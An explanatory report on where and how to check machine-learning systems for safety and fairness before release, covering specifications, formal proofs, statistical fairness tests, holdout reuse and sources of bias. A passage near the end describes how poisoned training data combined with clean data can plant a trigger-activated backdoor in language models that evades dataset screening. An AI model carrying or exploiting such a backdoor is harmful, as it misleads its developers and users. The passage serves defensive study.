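# Checking AI systems for safety and fairness between evaluation and release

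## The stages of development and the places a check can go

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and public agencies use them to decide who gets help with housing. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell general-purpose language models that write text and software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers measure how well a model does on examples it did not see in training. Even if it scores well, they must still check it for safety and fairness before anyone relies on it.

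A good score means that the model is usually right on cases resembling its data, but its mistakes may still be intolerable or fall mostly on one group of people. To keep such a model from being released, somebody has to write down what the model must and must not do, test it against that list, and have the power to hold it back. This check could happen at several points in a model's development.

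### The four stages

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages, which in plain words are data collection, model development, evaluation and deployment.

In the first stage, a team gathers examples, cleans them, labels them where necessary and sets some aside. For a lending model, an example is a past applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the label is whether that person repaid. The team later tests the model on the examples it set aside, called held-out data, because only data that played no part in training can give an unbiased test.

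Model development comes next. Engineers choose a type of model, define a loss function (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are) and run a training procedure that adjusts the model to reduce that number. In the evaluation stage, testers run the model on held-out data and measure its errors, sometimes adding cases chosen to probe a weakness. In deployment, software engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, watch how it performs and update it.

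| Stage | Lending model | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data engineers and credit analysts produce a table of past applicants, with a held-out portion | Developers and data workers produce a filtered collection of text and other material, much of it from the internet |
| Model development | Modelers, with advice from the staff who will use the model, produce a scoring model | Researchers and engineers produce a base model and train it further into an assistant; contract workers rate its answers |
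| Evaluation | Validators produce findings on the model's reliability and limits | In-house teams and outside testers produce scores and written findings on abilities and risks |
| Deployment | Software staff and loan officers produce a working approval system and a record of how the loans turned out | Product engineers produce a chat service or programming interface, with filters and monitoring around the model |

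The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes good practice for banks' models of the first kind. Development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Testing may cover applicants the model has not seen and applicants from a different period than the training data. The people who challenge the model should have the expertise to criticize it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", although a bank with an urgent need may use a model sooner with suitable controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe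 practices or a breach of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes language models.

Developing a language model takes more steps and far more money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first round of training, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines that model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The report lists six stages, and evaluation is not one of them. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until tests show that the model meets their specifications, so it is hard to say when development ends and evaluation begins.

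The table leaves out the communities an AI system affects. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) lists them among six groups with a stake in a system, along with leaders, designers, developers, deployers and end-users. A loan applicant, for example, may never use the model or even know that it exists, and has the most to lose from its mistakes.

### Safety and fairness requirements

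A safety requirement states a harm that the system must not cause, or a behavior that it must keep up, and the conditions under which this holds. A fairness requirement limits how differently the system may treat people because of the group they belong to. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a monograph on mathematical methods for proving facts about neural networks, give three examples of properties that standard training does not aim at:

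- Robustness: the model should behave similarly on similar inputs.
- Fairness: the output should not depend too much on a legally protected attribute such as gender or race.
- Monotonicity: if one input ranks above another, its output should too. For a lender this could mean that a higher income, with everything else equal, never lowers an applicant's score.

A requirement can be written as a pair (φ, ψ), where the precondition φ is the set of inputs the requirement covers and the postcondition ψ is the set of acceptable outputs for those inputs. If f is the model and f(φ) is the set of its outputs on φ, the model meets the requirement when f(φ) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every output is acceptable. For example, φ could contain every rotation of a car photograph by up to d degrees in either direction, and ψ could contain only the answer "car".

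A lender can write requirements of this form fairly easily, because each field on a loan application has a meaning. Singh and colleagues concede that requirements extending beyond the neighborhood of a particular test example are difficult to formulate for images and text, where individual features have no clear meaning. For example, a developer may want a language model never to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it is hard to say which strings of text belong in φ.

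The fairness property above concerns one applicant at a time. Changing an applicant's gender should barely change the score. Another common approach is to measure the *group error gap*, the difference between two groups in how often the model makes errors that harm their members. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy men and 1,000 creditworthy women apply for loans, and the model refuses 50 of the men and 120 of the women. The rates of wrongful refusal are 5% and 12%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. A lender could require a gap of at most, say, 2 percentage points on held-out applicants.

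Measures of fairness can conflict when the groups differ in how often their members repay. In that case, a model that approves some people who go on to default cannot give both groups the same repayment rate among approved applicants, the same rate of wrongful refusals and the same rate of wrongful approvals all at once. Someone therefore has to pick the measure before the test.

### Release and internal use

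Release is when people outside the development team first use a system or are judged by it. A lending model, for example, is released when it scores its first real applicant, even if its intended users are all bank employees. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, define "production" in nearly the same way, as the setting where a product or service becomes available to its intended audience.

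Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before release. A bank has little reason to use a lending model this way, since the model has few uses besides scoring people, but a language model is useful to its developer as soon as it works. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

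The interval can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives February 24 as the date the first early version became available inside the company. Anthropic published the card, which describes the model's training and tests, six weeks later, on April 7. Even then it gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Release can also happen in degrees. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

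How long a developer may use a model privately is now a policy question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a company wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, backs the proposal and would also require that the public have access to the model during the wait.

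### Five places for a check

With release and internal use as landmarks, a check can go in five places.

1. **On the data.** Before training, the team looks at the examples themselves: whether the labels are right, whether every group appears in sufficient numbers, whether dangerous material has slipped in. No model exists yet, so there is no behavior to test.
2. **During training.** The team tests checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, or builds the requirement into the training procedure. Singh and colleagues describe a method of the latter kind, certified training. A verification program measures how far the model is from meeting a specification, and the training procedure adjusts the model to close the distance. This costs more than checking a finished model, because the verification program has to run at every training iteration.
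3. **Before internal use.** The developer tests the model before its own staff start relying on it. Anthropic did this for the first time with Mythos Preview, holding a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.
4. **Between evaluation and release.** The developer compares the finished model with its written requirements, and the model passes or fails. This is a release check. It ends in a decision, where an evaluation ends in scores or findings.
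5. **After release.** The developer watches the system at work. One thing to watch for is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it meets in use. A lender can also compare the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did, although it has to wait for the loans to run.

The third and fourth places for a check may be weeks apart for a language model, but they nearly coincide for a lending model because it gets very little internal use.

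Kim and colleagues recommend that outside assessors examine a system at several points, ideally after each stage, because problems caught early are typically easier and cheaper to fix. They accept that practical constraints will often mean fewer assessments.

### A development cycle with a check before release

Singh and colleagues state the fourth position most clearly, in a development cycle they propose for neural networks in any field. The team first collects data representative of the intended use and trains the model to be as accurate as possible on test inputs of the same kind. A domain expert then writes formal specifications, by hand or with an algorithm, for how the model should behave in different real situations.

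Next the expert checks the model against the specifications. If the model meets them, it is fit for deployment. If not, the team repairs it, for example by fine-tuning (further, smaller-scale training), and the expert checks it again. They repeat these steps until the team has the balance it wants between accuracy, safety and running cost. Once the model is in use, a monitoring system checks for distribution shift and sends representative samples of the unfamiliar inputs to the experts, who write new specifications. The team then repairs the model again or fully retrains it.

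In this cycle, a model can pass without meeting every specification, since Singh and colleagues allow a standard that requires only a significant fraction of them. The check also has to measure usefulness alongside safety and fairness. They point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust but nearly useless. Similarly, a bank that refuses every applicant has a group error gap of zero.

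The order of the steps is more debatable. In this cycle the expert writes the specifications after the first round of training. Ashmore and colleagues put requirements at the start, as an input to data collection, which seems safer. A lender that first considers the group error gap after the model is finished may find that its held-out data contains too few members of one group to measure the gap. However, a team using this cycle can still write its specifications early and apply them late, and the case for a check before release does not depend on when they are written.

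Paleyes and colleagues stress that in real projects the stages often run partly in parallel and feed back into one another, and they call the four-stage scheme "a useful abstraction" rather than a timeline. Where to draw the boundaries is also partly a choice. Kim and colleagues put two separate stages before data collection, one for deciding what problem to solve and one for turning it into a technical task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups its principles for managing AI agents (systems that act with some autonomy) under three headings: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring.

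Because of these loops, each version that a developer means to release has its own moment between evaluation and release. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview throughout training and also kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards. It specifies that the results in the system card come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it states otherwise. A release check needs to be equally specific, because a pass applies only to the version tested. If the developer later fine-tunes that model, the new version has not yet passed any check.

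## How a conformity check differs from an evaluation

Suppose a lender's testers find that a new model refuses 10% of creditworthy men and 11.5% of creditworthy women. This is an evaluation, because it ends in a measurement. A conformity check ends in a pass or a fail, so the lender also needs a limit on the gap between the two rates and a rule for how sure it must be that the true gap is below that limit. The rule is easy to forget, even though it can change whether the model passes.

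### Evaluation, verification, validation and conformity assessment

*Evaluation* measures what a model does. *Verification* checks whether the model meets its written requirements, and *validation* checks whether those requirements are the right ones. If the lender's requirements limit the gap in wrongful refusals but omit interest rates, its model can pass verification even if it sets higher rates for women than for equally reliable men. Validation is supposed to catch that omission.

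Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, separate checking the requirements from checking that the model meets them. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a case that a machine-learning component is safe. Before anyone verifies the model, domain experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe the results. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe the product of verification as auditable evidence that the model will continue to meet its requirements on inputs that were not in the training data.

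Usage varies elsewhere. A bank's validators may do both jobs, and machine-learning engineers often use "validation data" to mean data that helps them tune a model. NIST, the US standards agency, is still working on the vocabulary and asks readers of its draft framework for AI testing how they would define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

*Conformity assessment* is the broadest of these terms. The British standards body BSI describes it as the process of demonstrating whether specified requirements are met. It includes testing, inspection, verification, validation and certification, and either the product's maker or someone else can carry it out. According to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), the provider of a high-risk system demonstrates compliance with the Act either through its own internal procedure or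 through a notified body, an outside organization designated for the job. A conformity check is the step in this process that compares a system with its specifications and ends in a pass or a fail.

### Four documents that can look like a check

Scoring a model on a benchmark without a pass threshold is an evaluation. If a model gives safe answers to 92% of a set of dangerous requests, nobody can say whether it passed. If the developer had written down beforehand that any score under 95% would block release, the model would have failed the conformity check. The threshold has to be set first, because a developer who already knows the score can always choose a threshold that the model meets.

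A red-team report is harder to classify. Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave, then write up what they find. Buscemi and colleagues include red-teaming in a list of ways to verify compliance with the AI Act. The list separates controls, which are procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. It classes red-teaming as a test, but the assessor only examines whether adversarial testing takes place, and the findings don't have to meet any threshold. A developer whose red team found forty serious failures could satisfy this requirement as well as one whose red team found none. To make the report part of a conformity check, the developer would need a rule such as "no tester obtains working instructions for a weapon within 100 hours of trying".

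Most of a system card, such as Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, is evaluation. It records a conformity check only where it gives a pre-existing requirement, the test result, and the decision that followed.

Readers of a signed audit need to check which statement the auditor signed, because audits of different things can all end in a pass. If the statement is "the lender tests its models every quarter and keeps records," the auditor has checked the lender's procedures, which might be excellent even if the model is unfair. An auditor has checked the model itself if the signed statement is "the gap in wrongful refusals is below 3 percentage points among applicants like last year's."

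### Writing a specification

RBC Borealis' *Machine Learning Certification*, a guide from the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, offers a sentence with three blanks. The model is known to have a certain property, up to a certain threshold, over a certain range of inputs. Each way of filling in the blanks gives one specification. The lender could write:

- **Property:** the model wrongly refuses creditworthy women and creditworthy men at similar rates.
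- **Threshold:** the rates differ by no more than 3 percentage points.
- **Input range:** creditworthy adults applying for a personal loan of up to $20,000.

In the notation of Singh and colleagues, the input range is the precondition φ, and the property and threshold together form the postcondition ψ. The simplest specifications apply to each output separately, so a single bad output violates them. The lender's specification is about rates across a population, so one wrongful refusal is not enough to violate it. Singh and colleagues cover specifications of this kind by letting φ and ψ describe probability distributions as well as sets.

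Choosing the threshold is the hard part. RBC Borealis finds little literature on how to do it, or on how to explain to the people affected what a given number means. Hawkins and colleagues suggest drawing on the performance of the current system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users. For example, the limit on missed cancers for a screening model might depend on how many cancers human specialists miss and on whether a doctor will review the result. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on one overall number. An accuracy score counts reading a 40 mph sign as 30 the same as reading it as 70, even though the second mistake is much worse.

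Vague requirements have to become measurable ones. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians in their correct positions when it is 50 meters from a crossing. The model draws boxes around people in camera images, so this becomes a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The model must also detect people in a defined area with at least 93% accuracy and meet robustness requirements, such as finding people whatever their pose. At each step somebody decides that the measurable version is close enough to the original, and testing the model cannot show whether that decision was right.

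### Formal proof

One way to check a system against a specification is to prove that every input in φ produces an acceptable output, or f(φ) ⊆ ψ. Ordinary testing can't prove this, because φ usually contains infinitely many inputs and a tester can try only some of them.

RBC Borealis illustrates the idea with a simple model, y = x². The robustness specification requires that if the input is within 0.3 of 1, the output is within 0.3 of the output at 1, which is also 1. So φ is the range from 0.7 to 1.3, and ψ is the same range for outputs. Because x² increases for positive numbers, we only need to check the two ends. The outputs run from 0.7² = 0.49 to 1.3² = 1.69, which extends beyond the permitted range on both sides, so the model fails. The input 1.2 is a counterexample because it gives 1.44.

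If we keep the limit on the output but narrow the inputs to the range from 0.84 to 1.14, the outputs run from 0.7056 to 1.2996, and the same model passes. A developer can turn a fail into a pass by narrowing the range of inputs it makes promises about, so a pass means little to a reader who hasn't seen that range.

A neural network has too many parts to check by hand. RBC Borealis describes several kinds of tool that automate the check. Some translate the model and the negation of the specification into logical constraints, then search for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if an exhaustive search finds none, the specification holds. The search can take years in bad cases.

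Other tools are faster because they approximate. They start with a shape that covers all the inputs in φ, push it through the network one layer at a time, and enlarge it where necessary so that it covers every output the network could produce. If the final shape lies inside ψ, the specification holds. If part of it lies outside ψ, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain real outputs or may come only from the approximation.

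This can go wrong in the small example if the same function is written as x² + x − x and a simple tool tracks the range of each term separately. For inputs from 0.84 to 1.14, the tool calculates a lower bound by taking the smallest x², adding the smallest x and subtracting the largest x, which gives 0.41. Its upper bound is 1.60. The tool fails to prove a true specification because it doesn't account for the added x and the subtracted x being the same number. It could split the range into pieces and check each one, but near the top end the pieces would have to be narrower than 0.0004.

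Singh and colleagues call such verifiers *incomplete* because they can fail to prove a true specification, though whatever they prove is true. In a release check, an incomplete verifier can reject a good model but won't clear a bad one, as long as the specification is right. More precise verifiers reject fewer good models but need more computation.

Proofs of fairness exist for small networks. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 50 neurons on public datasets and tested whether changing only a person's gender, age or ethnicity could change the decision. To compare two people at once, their tool joins two copies of the network and searches for two nearly identical people who get different decisions. It ignores decisions below a chosen level of confidence, since every classifier has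 a borderline where tiny differences change the decision.

The tool took about 10 seconds to prove that a network classifying people as good or bad credit risks was fair with respect to gender. The confidence threshold was 0.5, which covers practically every decision when there are only two possible answers. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, the tool found counterexamples for gender at every confidence level. For ethnicity, it found counterexamples even among decisions made with more than 99% confidence. The first proof for ethnicity took 171 minutes and covered only decisions made with more than 99.9% confidence.

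Even the credit result leaves the lender's question open. Changing an applicant's gender may not change the model's decision, yet the model may still refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, for instance because it penalizes career breaks and more women have taken them. A formal proof is the strongest evidence available, but it covers only the property someone was able to write down. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note that knowing an image network's answer stays the same under any change of less than 0.06 in the pixel values is little help in predicting how the network will perform in the rain.

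### A statistical test

The lender's own specification concerns rates among future applicants. Nobody can list those applicants in advance, so the lender can only estimate the rates from a sample, and its check has to allow for chance differences between the sample and future applicants. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) build such a check into the end of a training procedure. They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

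The user supplies a measure of bad behavior, g, which is zero or less when the behavior is acceptable, and a small probability δ. For the lender, g could be the gap minus 3 percentage points, and δ could be 5%. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It splits the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Using only D₁, it trains and selects a single candidate model that it predicts will be accurate and will pass the test to come.
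3. Using D₂, it calculates an upper bound on g for that candidate, at confidence level 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Let a(D) be whatever the algorithm a returns when it receives data D. The guarantee is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where "no solution found" counts as acceptable. The probability describes the procedure. If the lender used it on many different samples, at most 5% of the runs would return a model that breaks the limit. This is different from being 95% sure about the one model that the lender has in front of it.

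Now take the lender's numbers. It tests 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each group, and the model wrongly refuses 10% of the men and 11.5% of the women. The measured gap is 1.5 points, comfortably inside the 3-point tolerance. But another 2,000 applicants would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error, which measures how much the gap varies from sample to sample, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.115 × 0.885 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0138,

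or about 1.4 points. For a one-sided 95% bound, the lender multiplies this by 1.645 and adds it to the measured gap: 1.5 + 2.3 = 3.8 points. The true gap could plausibly be above 3, so the check cannot pass the model. The check hasn't shown that the model is unfair, either. There is simply too little data to tell.

With 4,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the standard error halves, the bound falls to about 2.6 points, and the model passes. About 2,300 per group would have been just enough for it to pass.

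This calculation assumes that the measured gap varies around the true one in a bell curve, which is nearly but not exactly right. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. A stricter lender could use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It would need far more data:

| Creditworthy applicants per group | Measured gap | Upper bound, bell-curve method | Upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality |
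|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.8: no pass | 7.0: no pass |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 2.6: pass | 4.2: no pass |
| 16,000 | 1.5 points | 2.1: pass | 2.9: pass |

Most statisticians would consider the bell-curve method accurate enough for samples this large. But at 4,000 applicants, the choice of method decides whether the model passes, so the specification should state the method as well as the threshold.

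Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithms on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, a difference of about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a website that explains the work. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 points with a probability of roughly 95%. In a second experiment, the researchers predicted whether a student's grades would average above 3.0 and imposed five definitions of fairness in turn. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five.

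When an algorithm returns "no solution found", somebody still has to decide what to do next. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests going back to the existing solution if there is one, but does not assume that it meets the constraints. A lender that rejects a new model because its gap could be 3.8 points may therefore keep using an old one whose gap is 6. The paper also acknowledges that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" would count as Seldonian, so the guarantee alone does not make an algorithm useful.

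### A documented argument

Many requirements are too broad for a single proof or statistical test. For example, no calculation can turn "the car must not hit pedestrians" into a number. For such requirements, AMLAS calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it until each piece is small enough to settle with evidence. For the car, the top claim is that the pedestrian detector meets the safety requirements that the car's designers assigned to it. One claim below it is that the measurable requirements, such as the one about the size of the boxes, are a valid translation of the original ones. The evidence for this is the record of the experts' review or the simulations. Another claim at the same level is that the model meets those measurable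 requirements. This claim is divided into performance and robustness, and then into one claim for each requirement, which needs at least one test or formal proof. Separate branches cover the claims that the data and the training process were good enough to support confidence in the results.

The safety case must also state its assumptions. One is that the car's designers assigned the right requirements to the detector, which the safety case for the whole car has to justify. The team must also explain why any gaps in its data do not matter. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognizes 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. This makes 16,856 combinations, and the team may have no pictures of some of them, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

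Such a case becomes a conformity check only when someone is responsible for accepting or rejecting it. That person's judgment replaces the calculation, so two competent reviewers might disagree, and a persuasive writer could get a weak case accepted. But a proof or a statistical test depends on the same judgments about what to measure and which inputs matter, and these usually go unwritten. The case states them, so a reviewer can object to them. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, so it would need considerable adaptation for a general-purpose language model.

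### Before or after the final test

Singh and colleagues first train a model for accuracy on test inputs, then check it against its specifications and repair it if it fails. RBC Borealis instead recommends that verification usually come after training but before the final evaluation on the test set. A model that fails verification has to be repaired, and the team should not modify the model once it has seen the final result.

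Hardt (2015), in the blog post *The reusable holdout*, explains that a held-out score is trustworthy only while the model is independent of the held-out data. Once a team changes its model because of that score, the data has influenced the model. If the team does this repeatedly, the score can keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same. Hardt mentions that this can happen with the internal benchmarks companies use before deploying an improvement.

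The paper behind the post, also titled *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), measures the effect on artificial data. The researchers generated examples with 10,000 attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time when tested on the same held-out data.

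That case is severe because the analyst consulted the held-out data about thousands of attributes, whereas a team repairing a model after a failed check may consult it three or four times. The damage from reuse depends on how much the team learns each time. A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), shows that if everything the analyst has learned from the held-out data fits into k bits, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

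The same reasoning gives a smaller penalty when a check reveals only "pass" or "fail". The team stops at its first pass, so the only possible history before a fifth attempt is four fails. The chance that a faulty model passes within five attempts is therefore at most five times the chance for a single attempt. A lender that wants to allow five attempts and keep the total risk at 5% can set the risk for each attempt at 1%. But at 1%, the upper bound for the model tested on 4,000 applicants per group rises from 2.6 to 3.1 points, and the model no longer passes.

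Dwork and colleagues propose a more flexible remedy, a program called Thresholdout through which the analyst must go to use the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy. If the training data and the held-out data give nearly the same value, the program returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If the values differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. The analyst can check a very large number of quantities, but the number of times the two values may differ by more than the threshold is limited. In the experiment with random labels, the program prevented the false 63% result. However, at the settings the researchers used, its reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points, which is too much for a lender with a 3-point tolerance.

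The simpler answer in AMLAS is to keep three sets of data. Developers build the model with the first and test it with the second as often as they like. The third, the verification data, stays hidden from them, and nobody runs the model on it until the developers consider the model fit for release. The people who collect the verification data also have a different aim, which is to find realistic situations in which the model might break. Hawkins and colleagues argue that developers who knew those situations would fix the particular examples without fixing the general weakness. For more critical systems, they suggest that the verification engineers may need to belong to a different team or even a different organization.

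Using three sets resolves most of the disagreement about order. The team can evaluate and repair the model on its own data for as long as it needs, then freeze the model and run the release check on data held back until then. A formal proof needs no held-back data because it covers every input in φ, so repairing a model until the proof succeeds does not weaken the proof. But the repair may have changed the model's accuracy, so RBC Borealis is right to put the final accuracy test after the repair.

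If the model fails on the hidden data, the team can go back to an earlier stage under AMLAS, and what it learns from the failure can influence the next version. The team then has to collect new verification data or count the attempts. New data may be hard to find when one of the groups is small. The lender in the example needs about 2,300 creditworthy applicants from each group for a single check, and it cannot use their data for training.

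## Where failures enter, from data collection to deployment

A release check examines a finished model, but the model's faults may have begun much earlier. If a lender's model wrongly refuses loans to too many women, the lender may have collected too few women's records, trained the model to predict the wrong outcome, or compressed the model after testing it. Some of these faults are easy to see in the finished model's decisions, but others also distort the test data or the specification, so a faulty model can pass the check.

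Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, name seven sources of harm, which can overlap:

- **In the data:** *historical bias*, where accurate data reflect an unfair world; *representation bias*, where the data contain too little about some group; and *measurement bias*, where the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters.
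- **In model development:** *aggregation bias*, where one model serves groups that need different ones; and *learning bias*, where a modeling choice widens the differences in performance between groups.
- **In evaluation:** *evaluation bias*, where the test data do not resemble the people the model will serve.
- **In deployment:** *deployment bias*, where people use the model differently from how its developers intended.

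### Choosing what to predict

US health systems use risk scores to find the patients with the greatest health needs and give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used model that predicted the cost of each patient's care instead of their health needs. The choice seemed reasonable because insurers already record costs and sicker people's care usually costs more.

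The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

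This model would have passed a release check that compared predicted costs with actual costs, even if the check had examined each race separately. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would have cleared it. To catch the fault, somebody had to write a specification about health and test the scores against medical records. The hospital had those records, so the test was possible before release, but the team would first have had to doubt its choice of cost as the target.

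Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer tried a target that combined cost and health on its own national data, and one measure of the bias fell by 84%.

A team could catch this fault before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that compared the candidate targets using only 1,024 patients and identified the less biased one.

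### Collecting and labeling data

ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, was meant to cover all kinds of natural images. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was significantly worse at recognizing some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

Testing the finished model can reveal this fault if testers count errors separately for each group. However, teams often split one dataset into training and held-out data, so a group that is rare in the training data is also rare in the held-out data. Suppose the lender from the previous section wants to compare a group that makes up 2% of creditworthy applicants with everyone else. With the same error rates and 3-point limit, it would need about 1,250 people from the small group, which would take a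 random sample of roughly 62,000 creditworthy applicants. It could instead seek out more members of that group for the test.

Wrong labels are harder to detect. Paleyes and colleagues describe automatic tools that label internet traffic by the application that produced it. They mislabel almost 100% of the traffic from some applications. If the same tool labels the held-out data, a model that has learned its mistakes will get an excellent score. The same problem arises when a court's risk model uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. Police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others, and a test against arrest records treats the resulting difference in arrests as a real difference in crime. Testers can find such errors only with labels from a better source.

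Someone may also tamper with the data to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor once the training data also included clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers (roughly, answers that go against human interests) from 6.7% to 15.7% under one set of standing instructions, but did not change it under ordinary instructions.

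Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every training example contains the trigger, the model cannot learn that the trigger matters. Screening datasets one at a time can therefore miss the poisoned set, which looks nearly harmless when a tester trains a model on it alone.

Testing the finished model covers the combined effect of all the data, but it will miss the backdoor unless testers use the trigger or something close to it. In the same experiment, instructions that resembled the trigger brought out part of the bad behavior, so testing with varied instructions improves the chance of finding it. These experiments used small models, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in the largest ones.

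### Objectives and inputs

Training usually reduces the average error over all examples, which gives small groups little weight. If a group makes up 2% of the data and has the same error rate as everyone else, halving its errors lowers the average error by only 1%. Reducing everyone else's errors by about 1% would have the same effect. Suresh and Guttag describe two other goals that can further disadvantage small groups. Training methods that protect the privacy of individual records reduce the influence of underrepresented people on the model, and methods that make a model smaller tend to preserve what it has learned about the most common cases.

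*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reviews further examples. A tax agency could train a model to predict how many dollars a person has misreported, or only whether the amount exceeds some limit. The two versions select very different people for audit. In medical data, different ways of filling in missing values can produce nearly the same overall accuracy but different gaps between groups.

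The choice of inputs caused a dispute over Upstart, a US consumer lender whose model used information about applicants' education, such as the name of their college. In 2020 Upstart and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax investigate. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the approval rates of Black and white applicants. They then built models with many different combinations of inputs and found one with a smaller difference, though it predicted somewhat less well. The search took so long that Upstart updated its model before the investigators finished.

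Testing the finished model works well for this kind of fault. The investigators could measure the difference in approval rates without knowing which input caused it, and a release check could have measured the same difference before any applicant received a decision.

### Compression after evaluation

A language model consists of billions of numbers, typically stored in 16 bits each. *Quantization* rounds them so that each takes fewer bits, which lets the model run on cheaper hardware. A developer may do this after evaluating the original, and people who download an open model often do it themselves. They may then check only that the smaller version still writes well.

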